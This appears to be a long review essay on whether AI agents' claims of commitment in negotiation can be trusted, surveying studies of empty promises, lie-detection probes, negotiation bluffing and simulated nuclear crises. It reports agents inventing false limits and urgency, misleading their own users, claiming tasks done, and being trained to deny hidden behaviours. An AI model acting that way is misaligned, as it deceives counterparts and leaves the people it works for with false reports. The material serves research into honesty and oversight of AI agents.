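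A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or running environment can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends on how the owner has set up the agent, so a checker can detect an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it.

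Four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent. The models had no tools and no information about when they would run. They failed in 45.9 percent of their responses, usually by making an empty promise and sometimes by claiming to have already done the task. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, failed in 4.4 percent, though it also served as the judge. The checker wrongly flagged some responses as failures, but excluding those, the smaller models' failure rate was still at least 31.5 percent.

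Telling the smaller models the facts about their situation, for example that they ran only when the user sent a message, reduced their failure rate to 25.0 percent. When they had a scheduling tool, the same information made no difference. Some still promised a reminder without using the tool to schedule it.

These were offers of help, and Tang and colleagues did not study threats. But the truth of "I cannot back down" also depends on a setup the agent may not know about. Tang and colleagues count "a colleague will call you back" as empty if the agent has no means of assigning the task, because one agent cannot directly commit another. "We will never accept less than $900" is likewise empty if only the owner could make it true.

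### Honesty by training

Among people, how far a listener can trust an unsupported claim of commitment depends on the least honest few percent of speakers. Copies of one model get the same training, so their honesty should vary much less. If that training made every copy act as though it would lose more than 4 points by lying, a listener who recognized the model could yield every time it claimed to be committed.

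Some developers do aim to make their models honest. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. A passage quoted in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". "Anyone" would include the other side in a negotiation. Claude may keep its opinions to itself, but in the standoff, if speakers who are bound say so, a flexible speaker's silence reveals that he is flexible. Only experiments can show how well the models meet the document's aim.

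An owner who can retrain a model may be able to make it dishonest about one subject. Cooney, Africa and Irving did this for research in *Did you lie?* (2026). For each hidden behavior, they had another model write roughly 2,000 questions, then trained open models on answers that displayed the behavior but denied it when a user asked. One resulting model assumed that its user was a woman and chose feminine forms when translating into French, then told the user that it had no information about their gender. The training also included trivia questions with normal answers, to limit damage to general abilities. A seller's lowest price would be a similarly narrow subject, though the researchers did not test one.

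It is easier for an owner to leave the model honest and give it a false limit, which the agent then repeats in good faith. At a prior of 0.2, the claim stops influencing the listener once more than one flexible owner in sixteen gives its agent a false limit, however honest the agents are.

### One record for many copies

If a lie by one copy of an agent discredits all the others, the owner has more to lose. In the repeated standoff, a lone speaker who lied gained 4 points and then lost 1 point a round. Suppose an owner runs 100 copies, each facing a listener in every round. The owner still gains 4 points from a single lie but loses 100 points a round once it is exposed, so the owner does better not to lie at any discount factor above about 0.04.

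The owner can also instruct every flexible copy to lie at once. This gains about 320 points in one round, and the owner needs a discount factor of at least 0.76 to prefer honesty, slightly below the 0.8 a lone speaker needs. A shared record is therefore much better at preventing stray lies than at preventing a change of policy. But if each lie has a one-in-four chance of being exposed, at least one of 80 simultaneous lies will almost certainly be caught, whereas a lone liar usually escapes.

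Listeners who pool their experience can also judge claims by how common they are. If the copies are bound in one conversation in five, listeners should believe their claims only if the copies make them in fewer than one conversation in four. Over 1,000 conversations, honest copies would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of reaching that limit. Listeners would need to know how often the copies are actually bound, but they could apply this test without detecting any individual lie.

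When many owners use the same model, an owner who bluffs keeps the gain, while the others bear most of the damage to the model's reputation. A record attached to the owner avoids this, but only if the owner can't easily start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyzes this problem for AI agents. A similar problem arises when an agent's code is replaced but its name stays the same. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address changes to an agent's code.

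The best evidence on cheap identities comes from ERC-8004, a public system for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its first months, when more than 170,000 agents registered. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two blockchains. The researchers flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as coordinated fake identities, depending on the blockchain. On two of the three blockchains, removing those reviewers' feedback left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no valid reviews.

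*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents share a principal. This would also help with claims of commitment, because the record of kept and broken commitments would attach to the principal, who can override the agent.

### What an agent can prove

If most bound agents could easily prove that they were bound, then by the unraveling argument a counterpart would treat a claim without proof as an admission that the agent was not bound. Software can offer several kinds of evidence, but each leaves the owner some freedom to back out.

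| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code the listener can read | The rule the program follows | Whether this program is the one negotiating, and whether the owner will replace it |
| Attestation by secure hardware | That specific, unmodified code is running | What secret code does, and what the owner will run next |
| Logged instructions | What the owner has told the agent so far | Later or unrecorded instructions |

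Reading the code works best for a short program with an explicit price limit. A language model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a rule from them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) says that full transparency is often unrealistic, and in 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that the idea of agents reading one another's code had not yet found practical applications.

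Secure hardware can protect a running program even from the machine's owner. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, it can also give a distant listener cryptographic proof of which code is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this to prove that an agent's reply had passed through a public safety filter, while keeping the agent secret. Verification caught every simulated forgery, and the system added 34 percent to response times on average.

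An owner could use the same method with a filter that blocks any acceptance below $900. The listener would learn that the filter had handled the reply he received. But the researchers warn that a malicious developer could trick such a filter, and the owner could still accept $850 by email. The listener learns even less from the proof if the attested program is secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model could audit the secret code inside the secure hardware and attach its findings to the code's digital fingerprint.

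A software agent can prove a good deal about its own program. To prove that its owner is also bound, it would have to show something like Schelling's enforceable bet, a penalty the owner must pay for accepting less than the agent demands, whether through the agent or some other way.

### Reading a model's internal states

A listener who could see whether an agent believed its own words would at least know what the agent had been told. Researchers try to detect such belief with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity while it answers. A probe must meet the same standard as a judge of human sincerity, so at a prior of 0.2 it must pass honest claims 16 times as often as lies. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claims, it must therefore catch about 94 percent of lies.

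In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that seemed to do better. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from at least 96 percent to 73 percent. The table shows the listener's belief after a claim passes, along with figures from a newer probe.

| Probe and test | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Belief after passing (prior 0.2) |
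|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 0.86 |
| 2025 probe, corrected | 73% | 1% | 0.48 |
| 2026 probe, best case | 94% | 2% | 0.80 |
| 2026 probe, same model in another role | 2% | 2% | 0.20 |

In newer work, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. The best result came from a model they had trained to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of these denials, just enough for the standoff. The model behaved normally with free users, and when it gave them the same denial, the probe rarely flagged it. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users, and they note that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. An agent whose owner had given it a false limit would presumably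 pass for the same reason.

Detectors have done worse in other tests. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that a prompt had called for, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on lies that models had learned in training. Guessing scores 0.50, and a listener in the standoff needs more than 0.94 if both kinds of error are equally common. A fourth detector, which read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

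von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes and found that every one failed at least one of three checks for misleading cues. Most did worse than chance when the false answer followed an instruction and the true answer broke it. This is a serious weakness in a negotiation, where an agent may be lying precisely because its owner told it to. Their own probe passed all three checks, though they expect that other misleading cues remain.

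None of these studies tested claims about being unable to concede. Cooney and colleagues also did not train models to evade their detectors, which an owner who wanted to bluff might do. To use such a detector, the listener would need access to the agent's internal activity, which usually only the owner or the company running the model has.

### Rehearsing with a copy

A listener may be able to run a copy of a software agent, refuse its demand and see whether it backs down, which he can't do with a human negotiator. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn in this way what the other will do. In the standoff with a prior of 0.2, a perfect test would raise the listener's average payoff from 4 to 4.2, so he should give up at most 0.2 points for it. The test is worth most, 0.8 points, when the prior equals the yield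 threshold.

One simulated run may not show whether an agent will keep its commitment, because the agent may choose at random. An agent that keeps its commitment half the time would do so in all of five runs only about 3 percent of the time, so repeated runs would usually expose it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) shows that, in theory, simulation can still increase trust and cooperation when agents randomise. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet studied such simulation with strategic agents in the real world.

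The copy must also have the same private instructions as the agent, and it must not be able to tell that it is in a test. Otherwise, an owner could tell an agent to hold in rehearsals and yield when a real deal is at stake. At a prior of 0.2, the test becomes useless if more than one flexible agent in sixteen can do this. An owner who expects a reliable test can instead deploy an agent that really will hold. The listener then faces more bound speakers, just as he does when people can prove their commitments.

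Even a perfect copy of the agent shows only what the agent does when the listener refuses, not whether the owner would then step in and accept.

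## What language models claim in negotiation and whether they follow through

In experiments where two language models negotiate, researchers can compare what each model says, such as "I can't go any lower", with its private instructions. An outsider rarely learns whether such a claim was true when two people negotiate.

### Flexible wishes presented as fixed limits

Pan, Lyu and colleagues made this comparison for 11,200 negotiations in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026). Two copies of the same model bargained over, for example, the price of a used car, an engineer's hourly rate or the division of camping supplies. The study used seven games and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In half the runs, both agents worked alone from written instructions. In the other half, one agent could consult a user, played by GPT-5.6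 Terra, before and during the negotiation.

The researchers looked for what they call preference hardening, in which an agent claims to be bound although its user is flexible. The user merely prefers something, or would accept an alternative as a last resort, but the agent tells the other side that the matter is an absolute requirement or beyond its authority. Agents did this in 2.92 percent of runs without a user and 17.35 percent of runs with one. One user explained that a figure was only a goal and asked the agent not to make up a tougher limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

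In the standoff example with a prior of 0.2, a listener should yield to a claim only if fewer than 6.25 percent of flexible speakers make it. If every bound agent states its limit, and flexible agents present their wishes as limits at the rates Pan and colleagues found, a claim would raise the listener's belief that the speaker is bound to 0.90 when the speaker has no user present and to 0.59 when it has one. The listener should therefore yield only when no user is present. This could not last, because owners would then tell their agents to make more such claims.

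The lower rate may also make agents without users look more honest than they are. In some games, their instructions contained little that they could present as firmer than it was. A seller might know only that the goods had cost 40 and that more profit was better, whereas a user would typically give the agent a target. The definition may also miss some false claims about real limits, such as when a car seller whose true minimum is $12,000 says it is $13,000. Agents with users also made more offers, averaging 5.0 compared with 2.9 for agents without users, so they had more chances to exaggerate.

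Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the classifying. Its labels for 20 negotiations closely matched one researcher's, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. But when the true rate is only about 3 percent, even a few false alarms can noticeably change the measured rate.

Hardening was only weakly correlated with an agent's payoff. The correlation was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation, compared with 0.39 for an extreme opening offer and 0.18 for conceding in small steps. This doesn't prove that hardening is useless, since agents may resort to it mainly when a negotiation is going badly. Agents with users earned 13.7 percent more on average, but apparently because of what the users told them. The gain disappeared when the user passed on the basic facts and then answered every question with "I'll leave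 it to you".

Pan and colleagues regard hardening as a possibly legitimate tactic and don't count it as misbehavior. Some of it would count as lying under the stricter rules of the negotiation test *PieArena*.

### "Final" offers that were not final

Pan and colleagues print a transcript that contains two such offers. Red has $100 to divide with Blue, and each side's agent can consult a user. Red's agent offered Blue $41. When Blue asked for $43, Red's agent repeated the $41 as its "closing offer". Blue's user told its agent to push once more for $43 and to accept $41 if Red refused. Blue's agent then told Red that $43 was "my final ask".

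Red's user had authorized $42. The user then told Red's agent to present $42 as a "firm closing offer", but to accept $43 if Blue refused. The agent promised to offer $42, but accepted $43 without doing so and reported that Blue had "held firm". In its private notes, it cited Blue's "final ask" as a reason for not offering $42.

Red abandoned its closing offer on its next turn. Blue's "final ask" was just as flexible, but Red never tested it, and someone who saw only the messages between the agents would have no reason to doubt it. Red's user explicitly asked its agent to call a flexible offer firm, whereas Blue's user asked for a last push and the agent itself chose the words "final ask".

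Pan and colleagues do not count how often agents abandoned offers they had called final, so the transcript shows that this happens but not how common it is. Even such a count would miss successful bluffs like Blue's.

The counts do include false urgency. Agents put unsupported pressure on the other side in 0.2 percent of runs without a user and 0.9 percent of runs with one. One agent warned that small concessions would leave both parties with nothing, while noting privately that 30 turns remained and the deadline was far off. Another threatened to turn to other buyers, although the game had no other buyers.

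Some agents also misled their own users. One invented a commitment for the seller, urging its user to accept a price because the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. Another said it would finalize a deal unless its user objected within two minutes, though the game had no such time limit. With a user present, 14.3 percent of agents misled or pressured that user at least once. The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A user whose agent reports that the other side cannot improve its offer therefore has reason to doubt both the agent and the other side.

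### Keeping to real limits and promises

An agent may break a real limit that its owner has given it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 price negotiations each. The other side was a simulator that followed a fixed rule and never crossed its own limit. In some negotiations, the most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept, so any deal meant that the agent had broken its limit.

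The leading models closed almost every possible deal, but they differed in how well they followed their price limits and the other rules. An instruction not to go below a certain price is therefore a weaker restriction on a language model than the same rule written into a simple program.

Zhang and colleagues' rules let an agent change its offer only in the other side's favor. The agent could still call an offer final and then improve it, but none of the six main measures records this.

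Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied promises instead of refusals. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of colored squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for each move. In one version, a player could promise to supply chips for some of the other's later moves, but could refuse when the time came. Every chip left at the end was worth 5 points, so a player who no longer needed help gained by refusing. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played on 80 boards.

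The researchers define a defection rate as the share of promised payments that a player did not make. It includes both payments a player was unwilling to make and payments it could not make because it had run out of the right chips. The latter resemble the empty promises that Tang and colleagues found.

Wyse and colleagues also let the players negotiate contracts. In one form, the game made the promised payments automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero. Contracts led to better joint results than ordinary trading. The improvement may not come only from binding the players, because negotiating a contract also gave them up to eight turns of discussion before play began.

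### Announcements that somebody else chose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured in April 2026 how often language models act against their own public announcements. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games for groups of three to five. Each model was told what it and the other players had announced, then chose its action privately. For every distinct combination of announcements, the researchers asked five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases.

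The experimenters assigned these announcements rather than letting the models choose them, so that every model would face the same temptations. As a result, many were ones no sensible player would have made.

Three of the games offer two actions and the other three offer six. If a model's actions were unrelated to its announcements, it would depart from them half the time in the two-action games and five sixths of the time in the six-action games, or 67 percent of the time overall if the games count equally. The observed rate of 56.6 percent is lower, which suggests that the announcements influenced the models' actions, though not strongly.

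Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. But Vanberg's human subjects kept their own promises more often than promises somebody else had made, which is a reason for caution about that inference. A model that chose its own announcement might avoid promising what it did not intend to do, or it might pick the most useful lie. An experiment that assigns the announcements can't distinguish between these possibilities.

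The study of six games is more informative about whether words alone bind a model. Its closest game to a standoff is the volunteer's dilemma, in which somebody must accept a loss or everybody suffers a larger one. If a model has announced that it will not volunteer and nobody else has volunteered, it helps itself and the whole group by breaking its word, just as a flexible speaker does by backing down before a collision. In the games with two actions, models broke their word more than 70 percent of the time when doing so was individually profitable. If a model announces "I will hold" and nothing else binds it, a listener should expect it to reconsider when holding would leave it worse off.

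Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken announcements. Most of the models usually did not acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers think this looks more like unreflective pursuit of the payoff than deliberate deception. But the models had not written the announcements, so there was no earlier plan to deceive for their reasoning to reveal.

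### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models chose their own announcements. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders stated publicly what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the statement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 without showing the models the scores.

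Payne's February 2026 paper reports that actions matched signals about 70 percent of the time overall, though the three models' rates average 66 percent. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal.

| | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 8 of 12 |
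| **GPT-5.2** | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 6 of 12 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 4 of 12 |

A threat is empty only if the speaker then does less than announced. Gemini did less than it announced about a quarter of the time, and Claude about a tenth of the time. These figures include mild and peaceful signals as well as threats, so they don't measure how often either model bluffed when it made a threat.

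The measure also accepts loose matches at lower levels of conflict. A full-scale conventional assault scores 80, and large exercises with troop deployments score 40. A model that announced the assault but only held the exercises would still count as having followed through. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so for those only the exact action counts as a match. This may partly explain why 84 percent of Claude's low-level actions matched its signals, but only 27 percent of those in the middle range did.

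Most of Claude's other mid-level actions went further than it had announced, and Payne describes its signals as minimums. None of its highest-level actions fell short of the signal. But Payne sorted the cases by what Claude did, so Claude may still have bluffed about extreme measures. If it threatened a nuclear strike and then sent in troops, the case would appear among the low-level actions, 13 percent of which fell short.

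Some of the options were themselves threats, such as targeting the opponent's major cities and demanding surrender, which was scored at 850. If a model announced this and then did it, its action counted as matching its signal, whether or not the model would ever have fired on the cities. Claude made threats at this level or above in 64 percent of its games and never launched an all-out nuclear attack, so we can't tell from the match rate whether it would have carried out its most serious threats.

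The models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, and Payne reports that it consistently failed to back them with comparable action. Some were so vague that it could hardly have broken them. In one game, for example, it promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent used nuclear weapons.

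GPT-5.2 behaved differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one deadline game against Gemini, it signaled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signaled a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose exactly that. One of the simulation's random accidents then turned the strikes into all-out war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 so often did less than it said, but that record was a poor guide once GPT-5.2 was about to lose for good.

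Two features of the simulation limit what it can show about claims of commitment. Each leader saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so a signal could build a reputation but not win a concession on the same turn. The side that escalated further also gained territory, so leaders had little reason to give way. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even when losing.

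Gemini cultivated unpredictability, as Nixon had, and described it as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Its private reasoning included the sentence "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Opponents rated Gemini's immediate signals highly credible 21 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for the other two models.

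Gemini also won the fewest games, but this is weak evidence against the tactic, because Gemini won only two fewer than GPT-5.2 and the two split their six games against each other evenly. The idea came partly from Payne's instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and given to dramatic gestures. When Claude played that leader, it also wrote about using an unpredictable reputation to keep its opponent guessing.

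## How language models respond to such claims

In theory, a rational listener ignores "I can't go any lower" when every seller would gain by saying it. It is harder to measure whether language models do the same than whether they bluff, because a model may concede for reasons unrelated to the claim. Early tests did not measure whether models believed such claims. NegotiationArena (2024) gave some agents a "cunning" or "desperate" persona but recorded only what each side earned.

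### Claims about price limits

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had two copies of a model haggle over cheap groceries such as rice, salt and bread. Each side had a limit, the price at which it could trade elsewhere. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal benefited both. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submitted a price and a written message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each side knew only its own. A side that didn't know the other's limit knew the range it came from.

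GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, then rated the transcripts on scales from 0 to 4. When one side knew both limits, that side's honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading claims short of an outright lie. The other side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.7, where 2 means the agent questions what it can't verify and 3 means it tends to trust. When neither side knew the other's limit, credulity fell to between 1.4 and 2.1.

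A second judge, GLM 5.2, scored the credulity of uninformed buyers at about 2 and of uninformed sellers at about 2.5. The credulity scores suggest mild trust at most, and they are weak evidence because the two judges agreed much less about credulity than about honesty.

One transcript shows how little a concession can reveal about belief. A seller who could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread announced in the fourth round, "I can't go below $2.30", and the loaf sold for $2.30. It looks like a successful bluff. But the price was the midpoint of the two offers, so the buyer must also have bid $2.30, and it did so before it could read the announcement. The buyer also knew that the seller's limit was equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.35, which made the chance of a limit of $2.30 or more about 4 percent. (An earlier false remark, that $1.50 barely covered the flour, may have helped.)

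The most important similarity between "I can't go below $2.30" and "I cannot back down" is that people can gain by saying either one when it is false, so a listener has to ask how many sellers with a lower limit would make the price claim. But a speaker who is bound wants the listener to know it, whereas a seller whose limit is $1.32 would rather hide it, since a buyer who knew could push the price down to that limit. A buyer can also respond to a price claim by moving a few cents, while the listener in the standoff example has to yield or hold. And these buyers knew that some price would suit both sides, so they never risked the kind of collision that a truly bound speaker causes.

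### The side that knew less got more

With all five models, the uninformed side took between 58 and 70 percent of the gain from trade, whether it was buying or selling. Standard bargaining theory predicts the opposite, that a side that knows both limits will take most of the gain.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trace this to the offers. Uninformed agents opened near the favorable end of the range they had been given, so their first offer was beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time. When both sides knew both limits, agents did this only 5 to 7 percent of the time. The uninformed agents then made larger concessions, but they had started from such an extreme position that they still finished ahead. Their informed opponents made slightly softer opening offers than usual and more generous final ones, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them eager to close it. The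 researchers compare the effect to Schelling's remark about weakness and strength, since ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position without anyone having to claim one.

In a further test with GPT-5.2, the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices. When the buyer was the uninformed side, the average price rose from 18 percent of the total gain below an even split to 10 percent below. It should have fallen if buyers had been paying more because they believed the sellers' misleading claims. When the seller was the uninformed side, removing the messages made no significant difference. The informed side's claims therefore brought it no visible advantage, even though its listeners sounded fairly trusting. However, both sides could write messages, so the buyers' own claims may have outweighed the sellers'.

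The result may not hold elsewhere. Each model bargained only with itself, the ranges always met at a single price, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the effect.

### Training for profit

The researchers used that smaller model to test the effect of rewarding an agent during training only for its share of the gain. Using two training methods, they trained some agents as buyers, some as sellers and some as both.

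Honesty fell in both roles after training. In the condition each had trained for, sellers' honesty dropped by 0.44 or 0.72 points, depending on the method, and buyers' by about 0.35. Trained sellers also became clearly less trusting, while trained buyers became slightly more trusting, by about 0.1 points, when neither side knew the other's limit.

Untrained buyers facing sellers trained by the more aggressive method paid more than their own limit on average, although their instructions said they could always buy elsewhere at that limit. No belief about the seller could justify this, because a buyer should leave if the seller truly can't go down to the buyer's limit.

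Messages helped these sellers close deals. When the buyer didn't know the seller's limit, 76 percent of negotiations with messages ended in a sale, compared with 30 percent of those without. When the buyer did know it, the figures were 63 and 2.5 percent. The buyers were clearly responding to the messages, but perhaps not to claims about limits. In one transcript from a model trained in both roles, the seller wrote only that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" while asking for more than the buyer's limit. The two agreed on a price above that limit in the next round.

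### Announcements in mixed groups

Different models may interpret the same words differently. Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Agents Lie* (2026), using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each group of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, saw all the announcements and then chose what to do. Afterward, it rated how much it trusted each of the others.

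The largest part of their argument rests on the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, and an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each diner nets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But each diner gains by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

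| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's average | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, announcing first | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama, announcing last | GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Llama, announcing first | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude, announcing first | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding and orders the cheap dish when others say they will order it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they falsely announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round their announcements were truthful.

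The payoff gaps are real, but the explanation for them is doubtful. A diner who cares only about payoffs should order the expensive dish whatever the others announce, so a cheap order could reflect a preference for cooperation just as easily as belief in the announcements. In all-Llama groups, nearly every agent announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so Llama can order the cheap dish even when the others have announced the expensive one. When a lone Llama announced first, Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80 percent of the time, while Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements only 55 percent of the time. When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents scored 4.38 points and the GPT-5.2 agents scored 1.53.

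Another game in the same study is closer to a standoff. Five agents each decide whether to go to a bar. An agent that goes scores 10 if at most two agents go and −5 if more do, and an agent that stays home scores 0. Llama agents almost always announced that they would go and then stayed home. An agent that believed four such announcements would also stay home, while one that recognized them as false would go.

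A lone Claude agent among four Llamas averaged 7.40 points a round when it announced first and 8.55 when it announced last. Since the bar was otherwise nearly empty, it must have gone in roughly three quarters of the rounds or more. GPT-5.2 averaged only 1.30 and 3.30, so it mostly stayed home. (The paper's summary calls the gaps in this game minimal, but its full results show the largest gap of all here.)

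An agent can distrust a tough announcement and still give way to it. GPT-5.2 stayed home even though, by the later rounds, it rated the Llamas' trustworthiness at about 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means that an agent will definitely defect or lie. It may have expected them to do the worst thing possible, which here was to crowd the bar, rather than simply the opposite of what they said.

### Talk in games of chicken

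*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) includes Snowdrift, another name for the game of chicken. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the standoff example, but both players move at once. Pairs of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) played ten rounds. In half the runs, each player first sent the other a single short sentence. The players were told that messages were not binding and that they should judge them critically.

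| | Both yield | One yields | Both hold | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 48% | 27% | 25% | 2.25 |
| **Messages** | 75% | 18% | 6% | 2.81 |

Talk made both players yield more often, which made collisions much rarer. It didn't help either player get the better outcome at the other's expense, as a successful claim of commitment would.

Part of the improvement is unrelated to persuasion. Without messages, two of the four models changed their move in almost every round, usually in step with their partner, so pairs alternated between both yielding and both colliding. Messages mostly stopped this switching. For one of these models, Qwen 2.5, Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions from all four of their games, varying the text the model saw. The partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points, but four unrelated sentences, beginning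 with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.

The researchers also tested a scripted message close to a tough claim, "I intend to prioritize my own highest possible score this round." They compared it with a promise to seek mutual benefit, after the partner had either yielded or held in the previous round. In Gemma 2, averaged over the games, the selfish message raised expected switching by 12 points if the partner had just chosen the cooperative move and lowered it by 24 points if the partner had not. The message's effect therefore depended on the partner's recent behavior. But switching includes changes from yielding to holding as well as from holding to yielding, so these figures don't show whether the selfish message made listeners yield. The researchers recorded the probability of each move, so their data could show this, but they did not report it.

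In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, 379 of them with the structure of chicken, and asked larger models to advise one of the two sides. In one part of the study, they gave six models additional text in which the sides exchanged nonbinding messages or signed binding contracts. Both additions slightly improved the joint result across all the games but worsened it in chicken. Neither side yielded in 6 percent of chicken cases without the additions, 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts.

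Cobben and colleagues explain that models often recommended going straight when told that the other party would swerve. That is the right response to a driver who will swerve, and in theory a driver who says he will swerve should be believed, because a driver who plans to go straight doesn't want the other side to expect him to swerve. The advice led to collisions because the models gave it to both sides. The contracts also existed only as text, so nothing stopped a side that had agreed to swerve from going straight.

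In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, human listeners yielded most often after hearing that the speaker would yield. The models instead took advantage of that announcement and did not yield. This doesn't mean they would yield after hearing that the speaker would stand firm.

### Testing the bare claim

None of these four experiments isolates a listener's response to "I cannot back down". In the grocery negotiations, claims came mixed with offers. In the group games, they came with several other announcements and a history of play. Lorè and colleagues came closest with a scripted message, but it stated a selfish intention, not an inability to yield. In the chicken stories, models read that the other side would give way.

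The standoff example would make a suitable test, with the model as the listener. A program draws the speaker's type with a stated probability and sends every listener the same fixed sentence. The model then gives a probability that the speaker is bound and chooses to yield or hold. Finally, the program makes the speaker's last move as in the original game.

Each version has a correct answer. Suppose that all bound speakers make the claim and that the listener knows how many flexible ones do.

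| Prior | Flexible speakers who make the claim | Belief after the claim | Best choice if nobody can talk | Best choice after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All | 0.20 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.2 | One in eight | 0.67 | Hold | Hold |
| 0.2 | One in twenty | 0.83 | Hold | Yield |
| 0.9 | All | 0.90 | Yield | Yield |

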